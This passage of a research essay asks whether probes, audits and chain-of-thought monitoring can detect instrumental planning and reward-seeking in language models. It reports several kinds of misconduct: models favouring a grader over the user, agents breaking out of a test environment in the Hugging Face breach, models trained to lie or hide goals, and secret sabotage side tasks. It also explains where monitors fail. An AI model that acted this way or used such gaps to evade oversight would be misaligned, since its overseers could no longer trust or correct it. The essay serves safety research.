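The gap also tended to grow over training in tests of coding style, such as whether the model used for-loops. It changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the late copies hadn't simply become more suggestible. The method also gave a sensible result on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. That model's gap on one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

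These results don't show whether the models treat the grader's approval as a means or an end. Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* to include both. A model would show the gap whether it valued approval for its own sake or sought it to keep training from changing its other goals.

Pleasing the grader might be a subgoal that has become general, but it differs from the key in one way. The agent picks up the key before it opens the chest, but the grader gives its approval after the model has finished the task. A model that pursues approval is therefore aiming at something that comes after the outcome its developers wanted, rather than at a step towards that outcome, as an agent that collects spare keys is.

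On a coding task, it helps to know which tests the program has to pass, so a model could learn to work out what the grader checks as a means to writing a correct program. It might then take the same step even where it conflicts with the user's request. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of text described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

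This looks like a useful step that has become detached from its original purpose. To confirm that, researchers would have to track the step through training, from tasks where it helps the user to tasks where it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues measured changes in behaviour and didn't test whether a particular pattern of activations represents the step.

Turner's mechanism can explain why these models appear to represent the reward process and act on it, although the results may seem to contradict Turner. If a model is reasoning about the grader when it succeeds, training strengthens that reasoning along with everything else that led to the success.

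### Steps that work everywhere

Training on many kinds of task could make a useful step more likely to become a goal in its own right. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

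Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts. If they divide them evenly among 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 attempts to practice a trick that works in only one environment. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10. In either case, the model could practice working out what the grader checks in all 10,000 attempts, as long as what it learns in one environment carries over to the others.

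Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument about search in 2019. Suppose training has a total budget $P$ and has to prepare a system for $N$ environments that each require different behaviour. Giving the system the ability to do an amount $x$ of its own problem-solving costs $f(x)$, and whatever remains goes into tuning its behaviour separately for each environment. The total benefit per environment is

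$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 100 and $f(x)$ is $10x$. With one environment, spending the entire budget on tuning is best and gives a benefit of 100. With 20 environments, tuning alone gives each one a benefit of 5, while spending everything on problem-solving gives each one 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it concerns problem-solving in general, but the same reasoning applies to any skill that takes a lot of training to learn and is useful in every environment.

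In CoinRun, though, variety made the agents pursue the right goal, because moving the coin away from the end of the level meant that agents that ran to the end lost reward. Adding more kinds of task doesn't separate the grader's approval from the reward like this, because the grader decides the reward in all of them. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve can score as well as one whose goal is to do the task well. Training could penalize the model for wrong predictions, but that would also teach it to predict better.

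The same reasoning applies to other motives that lead to high reward across environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, and that these motives pose different risks.

### Steps that stay tied to their context

Most learned steps probably never become this general. A policy gradient makes an action more likely in a particular state, and affects other states only to the extent that the network treats them as similar. The agents that collected spare keys did so in mazes much like those where keys had always been useful. The cheese-seeking agent pursued the cheese more readily in some mazes than in others. In Sokoban, the network usually found a new route when a wall blocked a box's path, so its planned pushes still depended on whether they would get the box to a target.

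Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context. In ordinary conversation, a model might rely on what usually satisfies users, and it might reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training environments. They therefore measure reward-seeking for a particular kind of input rather than as a fixed property of the model.

A step tied to one context can still be a terminal goal within that context. For example, an agent could value keys for their own sake in mazes and ignore them everywhere else. The context limits where the agent has the goal, and this limit is weakest for steps that were useful in almost every training environment, such as checking what the grader rewards.

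Even that step may not spread in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to show why, but it suggests that rewarding correct answers isn't always enough to make a model side with its grader.

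## How far can reading subgoals help to detect instrumental planning?

An agent that needs a key to open a chest will fail if somebody switches it off before it reaches the key. The same applies to almost any other goal, so staying switched on is a widely useful subgoal. If a model represented this subgoal in its activations, developers might be able to detect it before the model acted on it, even without knowing the model's final goal.

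### Steps that serve almost any goal

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the general argument. Bostrom's version, the *instrumental convergence* thesis, is that certain intermediate results make an agent more likely to achieve almost any goal in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are avoiding shutdown and gaining resources.

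*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals favor the same intermediate steps. For example, suppose an agent can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, into a room with three corners, where it can stay in whichever corner it likes. Its reward at each step depends only on where it is, including a reward for being off, and it maximizes its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible end states. Being off gets the top reward in 6 of them, so the best policy goes left in those 6 and right in the other 18.

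Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value under the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total over many steps into an average per step. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state, whose expected reward is 1/2. An agent at the door of the room has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three random numbers. With $n$ such options, the power is $n/(n+1)$.

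The proof assumes an agent that acts perfectly in a finite world and can see its full state. It also requires a symmetry, in which the options on one side of the fork include a copy of the options on the other. The result about shutdown applies to agents that discount later rewards little or not at all. "Most reward functions" is a count that gives each of the 24 orders equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that rewards that don't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking may be hard to find.

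The theorem is also limited to what the best policies *do*, so a lookup table that turns right at the fork satisfies it as well as any planner. Even if instrumental convergence is correct, a network need not contain a pattern meaning "stay switched on".

It is also unclear that ordinary training on final answers pushes models this way. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 prompts to 16 saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The prompts cover things like evading shutdown, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of this kind:

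| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After imitating example responses | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rise and fall is interesting, but the percentages are uncertain. At step 200, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers. The 1,024-token limit on responses could also have cut a reasoning model off before it reached its conclusion. Alparslan and colleagues point out that an instrumental answer doesn't establish an internal goal, because establishing one would require looking inside the model.

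The fall makes some sense, because solving a mathematics problem involves no threat of being switched off, and a final reward can strengthen a step only where the step helps. Agents that work on computers have more opportunities to benefit from instrumental steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's technical report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

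### What there would be to read

In the best case for a detector, outcome-only training produces a separate representation of each subgoal. An agent about to steal a password would contain a pattern for "get the password", which would appear before the first suspicious command and disappear if the password stopped being useful. A monitor could then stop the agent before it ran that command.

The Sokoban network is a less convenient case. It represents routes for its boxes, but researchers found no separate pattern for the current box that controlled what the agent did. A route can still be enough to predict whether a box will end up on a certain square. Similarly, a researcher might be able to detect a plan to delete a log file from its steps, provided they know to look for that event.

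If the behaviour is only a habit, reading subgoals may give no warning. The lookup-table agent stores only the direction of its next move, and nothing else about the key. A reasoning model's activations could hold anything from a full plan to little more than the next step, because the model can write its plan down and reread it.

### What a detector needs

An ordinary probe learns from examples that people have labeled with subgoals, so it can detect only harmful steps that people have already thought of. Kobayashi and colleagues' metacontroller found subgoals without labels, though its tasks consisted entirely of trips between marked places. *PRISM* (2026) trains a separate interpreter to turn a language model's activations into a written list of the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals that are steering the model at that moment. The interpreter's output is open-ended, so a subgoal that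 nobody had thought of could in principle appear on the list. But an instruction that is already in the prompt is much easier to recover than a step that the model worked out for itself, and only a step of that sort would reveal an unexpected plan.

The detector must also work in situations unlike those it was trained on. Developers have few examples of a capable model secretly working against them, so they have to train detectors on staged cases and hope that real cases produce similar internal representations.

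To indicate instrumental planning, a pattern that a detector finds must also drive the model's actions. Leela's network sometimes computes a winning sacrifice but plays a different move. A language model might likewise represent deleting a log file as an option but not do it, and an alarm at that point would be false, or at least premature.

Telling harmful subgoals from ordinary ones may be the hardest requirement. An agent that installs software often needs administrator access, and an agent with a long task should probably save backups. Both steps preserve the agent's ability to act, and the user would want both. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, and varies whether the rules permit the shortcut and how useful it is. A perfect probe for "take the shortcut" would give the same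 reading whether or not the shortcut was allowed. The detector would also have to read whether it was permitted, or leave that judgement to a separate check against the rules.

These tasks could also supply a good test of the probe itself. If the shortcut stops being useful, a subgoal representation should fade, like the pattern for the key when the chest is already open. (Whether the model wants the shortcut as a means or as an end matters less to a monitor, since the damage is the same.)

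### When bad runs are rare

Suppose that 100 of an agent's 100,000 runs involve a harmful plan. A detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless runs. It correctly flags 90 runs and wrongly flags 999, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of bad runs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

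A larger share of alarms are false when a model misbehaves less often. With 10 bad runs instead of 100, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs on a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while the later GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Detecting such behavior would therefore be much harder in Astra. Its result also doesn't rule out failures elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

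Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random bad case a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A high AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 56.8% at 2%.

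The table below shows what several detection rates would mean for the 100,000 runs. The second row uses a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an error in the code that set the alarm threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
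|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Goldowsky-Dill's, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The *AgentDecept* rows understate false alarms, because that study measured them per turn rather than per run. If a run has 20 turns and errors are independent, a 1% rate per turn becomes 18% per run, or about 18,000 false alarms.

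Such a detector can still be useful. In the original example, a flagged run is 83 times as likely to be bad as a run chosen at random, and somebody has to check only 1,089 runs instead of 100,000. If a second detector with the same rates checked the flagged runs, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 81 bad runs and about 10 harmless ones would remain, so 89% of the final alarms would be real. The errors would probably be related, though, because an odd but harmless run may well trigger both detectors. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) note in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the response is just to have the model try again.

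Someone also has to act on the alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to The Next Web, a team inside the company had noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment, and an alert on 27 June didn't stop the evaluation. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes detecting misbehaviour in a single run from raising useful alerts across millions of them. At a million runs, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms, so much of the checking would have to be automatic. Automatic checking can also be unreliable. Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), found that AI-written analysis of the incident was often wrong or missing key details.

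### Probes for deception

Most research on detecting bad intentions in activations has focused on lying, not on subgoals such as "get the password". The two are related, because a model with a harmful plan usually has reason to hide it. But a lie detector can at best show that the model is hiding something, not what it is hiding.

To test a lie detector, researchers need a model that is known to be lying, which is hard to arrange. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex, so identifying a lie poses the same problem as telling a subgoal from a habit.

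They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs show up in other ways. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, although nothing in the request indicates the user's gender. The best version used the trained gender in 78% of new situations like this one.

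Detectors that worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. Cooney and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5:

| Detector | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

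A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. That comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the chain of thought.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) got much better results on some of the same kinds of model. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. After a model's statement, they appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the model's reply was "Yes" and when it was "No". They tested this on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' project. The probe had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from a truthful denial of a goal it didn't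 have. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Cooney and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the trained liars, so part of their poor accuracy came from a threshold that didn't transfer to the new models. Hollinsworth and colleagues used larger probes and more varied data, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. They also excluded lies that a chain-of-thought monitor didn't flag, which may have left the clearer cases.

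Reading activations may not have been necessary, though. A much simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies. This had a median AUROC of 0.913 on these models, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Such probes can miss a hidden goal in settings where the model doesn't act on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It caught only 2% when a free user asked about the same goal. Perhaps the model in some sense doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. Either way, an inspection carried out only in that setting would miss the goal.

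Their results on agents come closer to instrumental planning. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated computer tasks, an agent does an ordinary job and, in some runs, also has instructions for a secret side task. The best probe identified steps of the side task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On one agent, the probe then caught at least 25 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a language model reading the same run.

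This is strong evidence that probes can detect sabotage under way, but not that they can detect a plan for it. The study counts steps as bad only from the agent's first action towards the side task, so a probe that fired while the agent was still preparing would count as a false alarm. The agents also had the side task in their instructions, so they didn't have to come up with it as a means to something else.

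*AgentDecept* is even further from reading a plan. The researchers ran transcripts from Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detects how GLM represents Gemini's behaviour, which could be useful for monitoring but can't reveal anything missing from the transcript.

Researchers disagree about whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. They recommend that organizations decide which threats they care about and build probes for those. Hollinsworth and colleagues' success with one large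 dataset suggests that a single probe may be enough for lies. The case for separate probes seems stronger for subgoals, since "copy the files" and "avoid shutdown" have less in common than two lies do.

Training on final answers can also change what a probe's score means. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their original domain was 0.376 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although nothing in that training penalized the model for what the probe detected. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank cases the wrong way round. (The four models varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.)

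*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation. If the true answer is also the answer the instructions call for in every example used to fit a probe, a probe for "true" and a probe for "called for" are the same probe. Where the instructions call for a lie, the two interpretations assign opposite labels, so their AUROCs add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.08 as a truth detector would score 0.92 as a detector of the answer called for. A subgoal probe could fail in the same way if, for example, it learned "get administrator access" only from tasks where the user had asked for that.

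Subhnil and colleagues compared failed solutions that a single step had ruined with others that could still have been rescued when they ended. One probe gave the ruined solutions the higher chance of being correct in 76% of comparisons, and another did so in only 40%, although both read the same layers of the same model. The difference came from how the researchers trained the probes, so neither probe's score directly reveals how the model distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

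### Auditing models with hidden objectives

An auditor starts with less information than someone using a probe, knowing that something may be wrong with a model but not what. A developer who worries about unnamed subgoals is in the same position. Marks and colleagues introduced several auditing methods in a 2025 study of language models with hidden objectives. One method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in case that message reveals something the model has learned to hide.

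*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and further training had taught the model not to confess. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

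The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to activations.

The tools that read activations did less well. One was a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often recognize what a feature responds to, so a sparse autoencoder might reveal a subgoal nobody had thought to probe for, but it gave the auditor little benefit on any type of model. Models trained to describe activations in words did better, beating plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

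Some of these tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them in isolation, but the auditor used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A stronger auditor might do better.

Access to activations helped when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it (40.2% to 46.9% with the milder training against confession), but made almost no difference when they had learned from examples of the behaviour. Neither training method resembles reinforcement learning on outcomes, but training on examples seems closer because an outcome reward contains no verbal description of a subgoal.

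These audits are also a poor test of reading subgoals. A habit of flattering users doesn't require a plan. The auditor using the sparse autoencoder saw activations from only 50 general questions, and a subgoal that forms in the middle of a long task would not be active during those questions.

### Reading the chain of thought

For now, reading what a language model writes is often the most direct way to find its subgoals. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. They give two reasons why reading a model's reasoning might continue to reveal its subgoals. The model may need to write its reasoning down because the task is too long to do in its activations, or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to.

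The first reason is more reliable. A transformer has to write out any series of dependent steps that is too long for its layers to compute, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain task. Xu and colleagues found limits on planning without written steps, which supports this, at least for models up to GPT-5.4.

Rewarding only final outcomes has mixed effects on how well a model's reasoning reveals its subgoals. It puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless, so the model has less incentive to leave out its intentions. Training that penalizes bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them without changing its behavior. But outcome-only reward also doesn't require the reasoning to stay readable, and Korbak and colleagues warn that the reasoning may drift away from ordinary English with enough training.

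Recent models have weakened the first reason. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects developers' disclosures. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can be monitored, and said the model can do many more tasks without one. It also said its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible.

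News reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning without writing it out, though OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If models move in that direction, more of each plan will be in the activations, so probes will have more to find and developers will depend on them more.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways reading can fail: the text may lack the relevant information, the information may be hard to understand, or it may be clear but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. Only the first strictly requires another source of information, such as activations. The researchers also had some success training models to write more informative reasoning, but it isn't yet known whether the improvement survives further training.

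Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model's chain of thought. The model must need its chain of thought, and the text must be readable and reflect the real computation. The monitor must also catch harm in the text, and do so better than it could from the model's actions alone. This last condition is easy to overlook, but in SHADE-Arena the best monitor that saw only actions already had an AUROC of 0.977, which leaves little room for improvement on that measure. The main advantage of reading a plan would be an earlier warning, which AUROC on individual steps doesn't measure.

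OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

### Harm without a plan

All of these methods could miss harm that involves no plan. An agent might delete a database because deleting files often fixed problems in training. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that there will be more such actions as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes work.

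They reply that the worst harms are different. To sabotage a project or copy itself to another computer, a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection, and current models would probably have to do much of that in writing. Cooney and colleagues make a similar point about hidden goals. A model that carries out a coherent strategy over many separate conversations may have to be aware of its goal in most of them, which gives a detector many chances to find it.

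The reply is plausible for a deliberate scheme, but a series of harmful steps doesn't always start with a plan. The XLand agent that made a ramp by accident seems to have identified its use only afterwards. An AI agent could likewise discover a security flaw by accident while trying to fix an error, and only then find a use for it. A detector would have no harmful subgoal to read until then, and might have only a few steps left in which to raise the alarm.

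A plan may also be split among several agents. Küsters describes the Hugging Face breach as carried out by many AI model instances that shared exploits, rather than by a single rogue agent. In such a group, one instance might find a flaw and another might use it, so a probe on either would read only that instance's part of the plan.
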